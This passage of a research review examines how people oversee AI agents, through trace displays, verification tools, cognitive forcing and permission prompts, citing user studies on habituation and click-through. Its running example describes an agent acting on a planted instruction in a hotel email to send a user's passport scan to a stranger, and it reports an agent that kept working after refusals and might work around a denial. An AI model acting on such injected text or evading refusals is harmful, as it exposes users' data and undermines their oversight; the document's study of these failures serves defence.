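In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result. The errors were small but changed the outcome. For example, one job was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

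For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
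|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find. People took longest and went back to the full trace most often with the list of requirements, so extra checking may explain some of the list's advantage.

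### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often cited the agent's process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a process is good evidence only if it would look different when the answer is wrong. For example, the right way to compare aquarium prices is to look up each ticket price, multiply by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it.

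Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). Now suppose Maria compares the date on the ticket with the date she wanted. If 95% of right bookings and 20% of wrong ones pass this check, a pass raises the chance that her booking is right from 50% to 83%.

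Showing the process can still help. Several participants felt lost when they saw requirements without the steps that led to them, and some found errors by noticing that a step was missing.

### Faster and more confident, with no more errors found

The final interface therefore combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

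The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the new display − average with the old display) ÷ pooled standard deviation

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The effect size, g, is the difference between these averages divided by the pooled standard deviation and multiplied by J. The pooled standard deviation, about 61.7 seconds here, measures how much individual results vary within the two groups. J, about 0.97 here, is a correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. So g is 0.97 × (−41.2 ÷ 61.7), or −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether g is positive or negative.

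| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

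The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 errors with the old display and the same number with the new one. Correct judgements rose slightly only because people no longer rejected two answers that were right. With the new display, people were more confident after missing an error (4.82) than after finding one (4.23).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers had filled them in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a green tick. This made the agent's report look like an independent check. Software would be safer if it ticked only what it could confirm from a record that the agent didn't write, such as the date on the airline's ticket.

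### Showing the evidence for an answer

HANSEL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues tested on 14 people, shows users the web pages behind an answer instead of a list of steps. In 96 tasks that the researchers analysed by hand, agents took an average of 12.3 steps, but a person needed only 3.1 of them to check the answer. The other steps were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed clicks.

HANSEL gives the log to a language model, which picks out the pages that the answer depended on. The software then repeats the agent's clicks so that each page opens with the same search terms and filters, and it highlights the relevant text in red. In one task, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Because the pages are live, a user could correct the location and see the right results at once.

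Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with ordinary links and a list of steps. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL. As with the redesigned Magentic-UI display, people became faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

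HANSEL keeps only what supports the agent's answer. If an agent looked up the price of a flight and also emailed Maria's dentist, HANSEL would leave out the email because it isn't needed to check the price. A tool like this can therefore help people verify a result while removing the evidence of what else the agent did, including anything harmful. The model also missed about one in seven of the pages that the researchers considered necessary for verifying the result.

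*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that instead links claims to evidence. The software records an agent's session, groups the entries into pieces of work and draws labelled arrows between them. One arrow might show that a file "supports" a claim, and another that a test "checked" a change. A reviewer can start at the final report and follow the arrows back to the original record.

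Maria would learn the most from a missing arrow. The claim "Tom knows when you land" would lead back to a real email, but no arrow would show that anyone had checked whether Tom still uses that address. The current version doesn't highlight such gaps, though Kim and colleagues propose that future versions should. Fixed rules produce the bottom layer of the record, but a model groups the entries and draws the arrows, and it can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one data analysis and one programming task, and did not test whether it helps people find errors.

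### Taking part in each step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) designed Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, to involve the user while the work is still going on (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*). Whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps, it pauses and shows the user an explanation, the formula and the cells the formula affects. The user can ask a question or correct the step. After a correction, Pista redoes the steps that depend on that step and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

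Sixteen people with some Excel experience did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed about half of the requirements with either version (53% and 50%). An average of 2.12 issues were found per session with Pista, compared with 1.75 with the other version, or about one extra issue in every three sessions. The tool itself had flagged some of the issues. People's understanding improved more clearly. When they explained what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with Pista and 2.9 without it.

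Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions, and that better ways of reviewing finished work won't be enough. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because the comparison version had no good way to review the work. Taking part also made at least one person less careful, because they trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Someone who has to be present at every step also loses much of the benefit of having an agent. That may be acceptable for a spreadsheet they will have to defend at work, but less so for booking a flight.

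When one formula changes 500 cells, Pista shows the formula once instead of highlighting every change. This would work just as well in a personal agent's log, which could show "archived all 40 emails from the airline" as one item. Maria could judge that entry in seconds if she remembered that one of the 40 emails was her receipt.

### Making people think first

A display can also briefly hold information back. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as committing to their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one version, people answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer.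 In the others, they had to wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, which closed a little under half of the gap with people who had no AI (49%). Over all the questions, forcing made no significant difference (57% against 56%), so people probably also turned down some good suggestions. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly from each other, so committing to an answer first may work no better than a short wait.

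People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not more difficult, than the designs with ordinary explanations. They tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants people to like its agent has little reason to use forcing designs. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The evidence on plans is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for work tasks, and three of the five drafts contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The people who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the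 difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, that group was less accurate than the control group.

Forcing should work best when the user already knows the answer. Before showing Maria the ticket, the software could ask which day she needs to arrive and compare her answer, "Friday 11 June", with the booking. Answering one question per trip takes little effort and could catch a wrong date. But a designer wouldn't think to ask whether she had planned to send her passport to a stranger, so forcing would miss that kind of harm.

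### Twelve lines of a log, rewritten

A test with automated readers suggests that actions that changed nothing are the safest to leave out of a display. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) had models look for attacks in 159 records of agents using computers, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.896 with the full record and 0.743 with a structured summary. Adding every action that had changed something to the summary raised its score to 0.855 but made it much longer. Summaries that focused on actions also seemed to leave out what an email had said and whether the user had asked for an action.

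Two other papers can help decide what to show users and in what order. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) has a severity scale that ranks money and credentials above messages, shared files and deletions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, recommends showing users any files that the agent opened, created or changed outside the task.

Suppose Maria's agent has an unusually bad day, and its log reads like this:

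| Line | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | `web.search` flights to LIS, 2027-06-11 |
| 2 | `web.open` airline booking form |
| 3 | `web.submit` order QX7P2, 2027-07-11, 284.00 EUR |
| 4 | `profile.update` airline site, payment_token=stored |
| 5 | `calendar.read` 2027-06-11 |
| 6 | `mail.send` id=5531, to=dental practice |
| 7 | `mail.delete` id=5534 |
| 8 | `mail.read` id=5529, from=hotel |
| 9 | `file.read` passport.pdf |
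| 10 | `mail.send` id=5537, to=guest verification, attachments=1 |
| 11 | `mail.send` id=5538, to=Tom |
| 12 | `task.create` "Check Lisbon fares", daily 08:00 |

Software could use fixed rules to turn most of this into a display. It would look up each message by its number, describe the message's effect, and compare the booking with the date and budget in Maria's request. The model would have to supply only the assumptions.

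| Heading | What Maria sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 284 euros (your limit: 300) for a flight on Sunday 11 July. You asked for Friday 11 June. | Line 3 |
| Data shared | Your passport scan, with "Guest Verification", an address you have never written to | Lines 9 and 10 |
| | Your card details, now stored by the airline | Line 4 |
| | A request to cancel Friday's appointment, with your dentist | Line 6 |
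| | Your arrival time, with Tom | Line 11 |
| Things deleted | One email from your dentist (restore) | Line 7 |
| Assumptions made | You would rather miss the dentist than travel later. | Written by the agent |
| | Hand luggage is enough. | Written by the agent |

Maria can understand everything in the display, though at eight items it's not much shorter than the log, which has 12. The wrong date is next to the right one. The display shows that the attachment is a passport scan and where it is going, whereas in the log she would have had to connect two lines and guess what the attachment was. She can also see the saved card and the cancelled appointment without knowing what `profile.update` means or opening message 5531.

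The display still leaves some harms hidden. The daily fare check doesn't appear at all, because it hasn't spent, shared or deleted anything yet. A fifth heading for tasks that will run later would fix that, if it also showed whether the task may buy a ticket. The deleted email is harder to fix, because if the dentist had written to charge 60 euros for the late cancellation, Maria would see that an email was gone but not that she owed money. The display also leaves out the hotel's email, since reading it changed nothing. If that email contained the planted instruction to send her passport, the instruction is still in her inbox. The table also wouldn't show a cheaper flight that the agent never considered.

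The agent's list of assumptions is the least reliable part. The most damaging assumption was that the hotel's email was genuine, and an agent fooled by an email is unlikely to list that. The rules can also miss things. A rule that recognises a passport by its file name would miss a scan called "booking.pdf" or a passport number typed into a message.

The warning about a new address also has to be rare enough for Maria to take it seriously. If her agent writes to two new addresses a week and sends her passport to a stranger once in ten years, a warning on every new address would appear about 1,040 times for each real harm. A warning only when an identity document goes to a new address might appear twice a year, or 20 times for each real harm. This narrower rule follows the control-room principle of few, informative alarms, but it wouldn't warn her about other kinds of messages to strangers.

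Even a perfect display would help little if Maria seldom looked at it. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a display that made her certain to notice and recognise every harm in the record would raise her catch rate only from about 3.4% to 12% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5).

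## What happens when the agent asks before every action

A confirmation prompt lets the user check an action before it happens. When Maria's agent is about to pay for the flight, the software holds the payment, asks her "Pay 284 euros for a flight on Sunday 11 July?" and waits until she allows or denies it. She doesn't have to remember to open a log, and when she sees the wrong date, she hasn't lost any money yet.

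If Maria always sees the record and can always stop the harm, and the other illustrative figures stay the same, her chance of catching a harmful plan rises from 3.4% to 22.4% (0.8 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 1). That is twice her chance if she opened the log every time.

That calculation assumes she reads a prompt as carefully as a log she chose to open. An agent that takes 60 actions a day and asks before each one would interrupt her about every 16 minutes during her waking day, and would stop work until she answered. "Allow" would nearly always be the right answer. The best evidence on what people do in this position comes from coding agents, many of which ask before they run a command.

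### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve by reflex. But the rate alone can't show this, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, someone who caught every harmful action and rejected nothing else would approve 99.99% of prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

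A better test is to insert an action that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

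The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated checker, which reviews an agent's actions without asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

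Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so they did worst on the commands for which a second opinion would have been most useful.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That later rate for clearly dangerous commands is barely higher than the 3% at which real users refuse prompts of all kinds. Some of the decline may come from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command and those who click without reading reach a fiftieth prompt sooner.

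The testers also had less reason to be careful than Maria would, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files or money at risk. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Older research on browser warnings also suggests that people are more careful when they have something at stake. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment in which people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did.

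So 13.6% is probably too low for people protecting their own accounts. It also comes entirely from coding commands, and Maria would find "Send your passport scan to Guest Verification?" much easier to judge. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers or the checker. It published the study to explain why it was making the checker the default.

Still, the late-session figure is low enough to cancel most of the benefit of prompting. If 80% of harms appear in a prompt and Maria blocks 5% of those, she catches 4% of all harms, about the same as the illustrative user who only sometimes opens the log. At 60 prompts a day, she would pass her fiftieth prompt on the first evening, though with longer breaks between prompts than the testers had.

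### When people are looking for danger

People do much better when they know that some of the commands are dangerous. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

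About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so we would expect a higher catch rate because of the prevalence effect. But the players had also chosen a game about spotting threats and had no other work to do while playing, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from how common the threats were.

Some players also caught more threats by refusing nearly everything. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every prompt.

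Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 35% of the commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script saved in the project. They missed it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, including a line that sent data to an outside server. Players missed 52.5% of the threats hidden behind a script name like this, compared with 28.4% of other attacks that send out data or run hostile code.

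Maria might see the prompt "Run saved task: online check-in?" after someone had changed the task so that it also emails her passport to a stranger. The prompt would show the same task name she had approved before.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, found 31 cases in which a permission prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. One asked to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command permits whatever code is inside the script. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have revealed the harm, because the prompt didn't show that code.

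### Turning the prompts off

Many people turn off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

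In the same data, 62% of users had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A "don't ask again" rule usually covers more than the user had in mind. Suppose Maria has approved nine emails to Tom and the hotel, and on the tenth she ticks "Don't ask again for email". She is thinking of messages about arrival times, but the rule also lets the agent email her dentist, her manager or a stranger who wants her passport without asking her. From then on, she can find such a message only in the log.

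Of the 290 reports of harm to files, 80 (28%) involved automatic approval. According to the analysis, some users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The 28% figure doesn't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than approving each action by hand. If prompts prevented no harm, we would expect automatic approval to account for the same share of harm as of work. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with automatic approval, which is close to 28%. But the two figures cover different groups of users, so the match may be a coincidence.

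### What browser and phone warnings showed

Browser makers faced a similar problem. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often users continued past each kind.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
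| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded most of these warnings, so users don't ignore every warning that interrupts them. The first two kinds were almost always right. People ignored the third kind most, and it often appeared because a harmless site had set up its security certificate badly. A permission prompt is closer to the third kind, since nearly every action that triggers one is harmless.

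Users also seemed more likely to continue past the more common warnings. In Chrome, 56% of the identity warnings concerned certificates from an issuer the browser didn't trust, and users continued past 82% of them. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and users continued past 57% of those. They also dismissed the more common warning faster.

Requiring more clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Of the Firefox users who took the first two of three steps past an identity warning, 84% took the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click until they get through. They didn't design the study to test this, but it gives little reason to think that an "Are you sure?" after Maria's first click would help.

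Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more careful either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, continued past 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, while Windows users continued past 8.9%. So Maria won't necessarily click through more technical prompts than a programmer, even if she understands fewer of them.

Android phones provide evidence about ordinary users. In 2011, they displayed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install an app in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. Another 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know it existed, although it had appeared whenever they installed an app from Android's official store.

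Three participants said they used to look at permission requests but had stopped. One had worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps displayed at least one permission request, so seeing one did little to help people identify unusual apps.

Those who did read the list often misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions about permissions correctly. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, but some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what this permission allowed, 30 people chose placing calls and 27 chose charging purchases to their credit card. If Maria's agent asked "Use payment services?", she could easily misunderstand it in the same way.

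The lists did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

### How people stop seeing a warning

Habituation is a weaker response to a message after repeated exposure. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision had already dropped dramatically by the second time a warning appeared. The usual explanation is that the brain compares what it sees with a stored model and, if the two match, relies on the model and takes in less of what is there. Maria could look straight at the fortieth prompt and mostly see what she remembers from the previous 39.

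A night's rest only partly restores people's attention to repeated warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 15 people viewed 40 different warnings four times a day for five days, while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and about 7.4 by the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, then fell again the next day.

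To see whether this affected behaviour, Vance and colleagues built an app store and had 102 students use it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students had to choose, install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and could lose course credit for breaking them too often.

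At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%. They had seen only about five warnings a day, or roughly 71 in total. Maria would get about that many in a day and a quarter if her agent asked before every action. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the rarity of risky apps doesn't explain the decline.

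Inattention may not be the only reason students broke the rule. The apps were safe, so nothing bad would have happened when students broke it, and some may have decided that it didn't matter. Users of a good agent learn the same lesson, because approving without reading nearly always turns out fine.

### Changing the warning or forcing a pause

A second group in the same experiment saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. The researchers made 16 versions, half of them animated, and switched to a new set of four every four days. This group also began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps, but was still rejecting 76% after three weeks. The changes prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Users may get used to the changes too, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the advantage would last for months.

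Constantly changing the look of a personal agent's prompts would also make it harder for people to recognise a genuine one, so a fake would be easier to pass off.

Other designs are meant to draw people's attention to the words that matter. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested some that only changed how a security message looked and others that briefly blocked the risky choice. To measure habituation, they had people respond to the same box repeatedly, then changed its text. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14% of people noticed the change at once.

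The box reappeared much faster in that experiment than it would in normal use. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), compared how often people saw the box. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change by about two-thirds. This suggests that asking less often could help as much as redesigning the box, which is one argument for saving prompts for high-stakes actions.

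An earlier laboratory study, also in Vance and colleagues' review, found that people ignored risky messages less often when the buttons changed position at random. All of these experiments on forcing or redirecting attention took place in single sessions, so they can't show whether people would still read the message after a month. A forced five-second pause on each of Maria's 60 prompts would also add five minutes of waiting a day, nearly all of it for actions she was right to allow.

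### What practitioners say they do

People who work with these prompts describe a similar decline, though many consider themselves careful. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

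A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the real share is probably higher, since people may not notice the change or may not want to admit it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every few seconds cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save. Others said they approved actions without much thought when they had a deadline.

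Many users try to save their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain wider powers over the computer, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but users still have to notice that a request is unusual. Habituation makes them less likely to notice, and a familiar script name can hide the danger altogether.

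Developers who are careful in other parts of their job don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Overall, 64% often did this for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

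Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. The survey can't show what causes the difference, but it suggests that frightening stories about agents won't be enough to make Maria read her prompts.

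Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to passwords. They may be more careful people in general, but Wu and colleagues point out that a comparison gives the reader something concrete to check. For Maria, a prompt could show Friday's calendar with and without the dentist's appointment, instead of asking whether the agent may "update event".

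These surveys record what people say about themselves, but decisions in real projects also point to declining scrutiny. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' earlier and later decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Better code from the agents could explain some of the rise, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Scrutiny seems to decline even in reviews of whole contributions, which take much more thought than answering a permission prompt.

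Practitioners also set limits that a personal agent can't work within. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Maria gave her agent that access at the start, because without it the agent can't tell Tom when she lands.

An agent may work around even a careful "deny". One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent that was helping to fix a fault. The agent later stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Agents often try another method when a user blocks the first, which is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if Maria refuses to let her agent email her passport scan to a stranger, it might type the passport number into the message instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let people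 choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Maria would need a button labelled "Don't share my passport with anyone", and software that applies her answer to everything the agent does afterwards.

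## Confirming only high-stakes actions, compared with reviewing records

If Maria's agent asked only before it paid someone, shared a document or permanently deleted something, she might get three prompts a day instead of 60. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse both work roughly this way. This design is better than asking about everything only if the system picks the right three actions and Maria answers those prompts more carefully than she would have answered 60.

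### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Prompts help most when a loss is large and hard to reverse, because they come before the harm rather than after it, as log entries do. Let L be the loss and s the share of it that the user can still save after reading the log. Answering a prompt correctly saves L, while reading a log entry correctly saves s × L, so the prompt saves (1 − s) × L more.

With the earlier figures for Maria's log, that difference is zero for the duplicate charge of 284 euros, because she can get all of it back. It is 25,000 euros for the house deposit and 18,000 euros for the passport scan. The passport scan is therefore one of the best actions to confirm with a prompt, even though it added little to the case for reading the log.

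*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The examples here come from Maria's trip.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Compare fares |
| Restorable | The user can restore a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private packing list |
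| Compensable | A further step puts things right at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Book a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Give a travel site access to her email |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it | Never act without the user | Send her passport scan |

Reversibility alone can't separate high-stakes actions from low-stakes ones. Deleting a sent message doesn't make the reader forget it, so the scheme treats intended messages to outsiders as irreversible. Sending Tom Maria's arrival time is therefore in the same class as sending her passport scan. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used alongside a measure of severity.

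An agent can also choose a more reversible way to do the same job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting an email for a person as fully reversible, but contacting a third party as hard to reverse. Chen and colleagues recommend in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task permits. If Maria's agent moves emails to a recycle bin that keeps them for a month, it may not need to ask her about each one.

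### Who does the sorting

A tool's maker can help identify which actions need confirmation. Many agents connect to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets makers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the user would be asked for approval. Under the makers' labels, 20 of these would have run without the approval that the ratings required, and 41 would have needed approval that the ratings did not require.

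The ratings aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider would see a change before anyone reversed it.

A model can decide which actions need approval as they come up. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs a model to require approval for irreversible or potentially harmful actions, such as submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase. Maria would therefore get approval prompts for the flight and the message to Tom, both of which she had requested.

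Sorting rules differ widely in how many attacks they catch. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of agents at work, including some agents that had encountered planted instructions. They could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and they counted how many of those actions each rule would have paused.

| Rule | Attack actions paused | Prompts per harmless task |
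|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 0.90 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1.57 |
| Ask by class, and watch for data leaving after the agent has read any | 29 of 29 | 1.57 |

The narrowest rule would have missed more than two-thirds of these actions. The last rule caught 11 more than the middle one because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. An agent can leak a passport number, for example, by putting it in the address of a page it requests. When the researchers treated opening web pages as ordinary reading, the last rule caught only 18. The 29 cases were selected from 47 successful attacks, so catching all of them doesn't mean the rule would stop every attack.

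Users can also sort actions themselves by setting rules in advance, if software first translates the tools' technical names into consequences such as spending or deleting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model on this translation and found that it identified the main type of action for 90% of 100 unfamiliar tools. But if a user had banned a whole type of action, the model would have failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model may make fewer errors on everyday ones.

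### Four designs and five conditions

The four designs fail at different points.

| Condition | Log read afterwards | Plan approved first | Every action confirmed | Only high-stakes actions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears | Usually | Only if the agent planned it | Usually, though a familiar name can hide it | Only if the sorter selects it |
| User opens the record | Only if she remembers | Yes, if the agent waits | Yes | Yes |
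| User notices the item | One line among many | One step among a few | Less likely with each prompt | More likely, if rarer prompts hold her attention |
| User recognises the harm | Can compare it with the result | Has to imagine the result | Sees one action, often without its history | The same, but has time for more detail |
| User can stop or undo it | Only if it is reversible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

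Plan approval has the largest gap in the first row. Maria's four-step plan didn't include cancelling the dentist, and it couldn't have included instructions from a hotel email the agent hadn't opened yet. Selective prompts do better because the agent asks when it reaches the action. But if the sorter misses a harmful action, it runs without a prompt, and Maria can then find it only in the log.

### Eighteen prompts, ten prompts or standing rules

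Yan compared three permission designs with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

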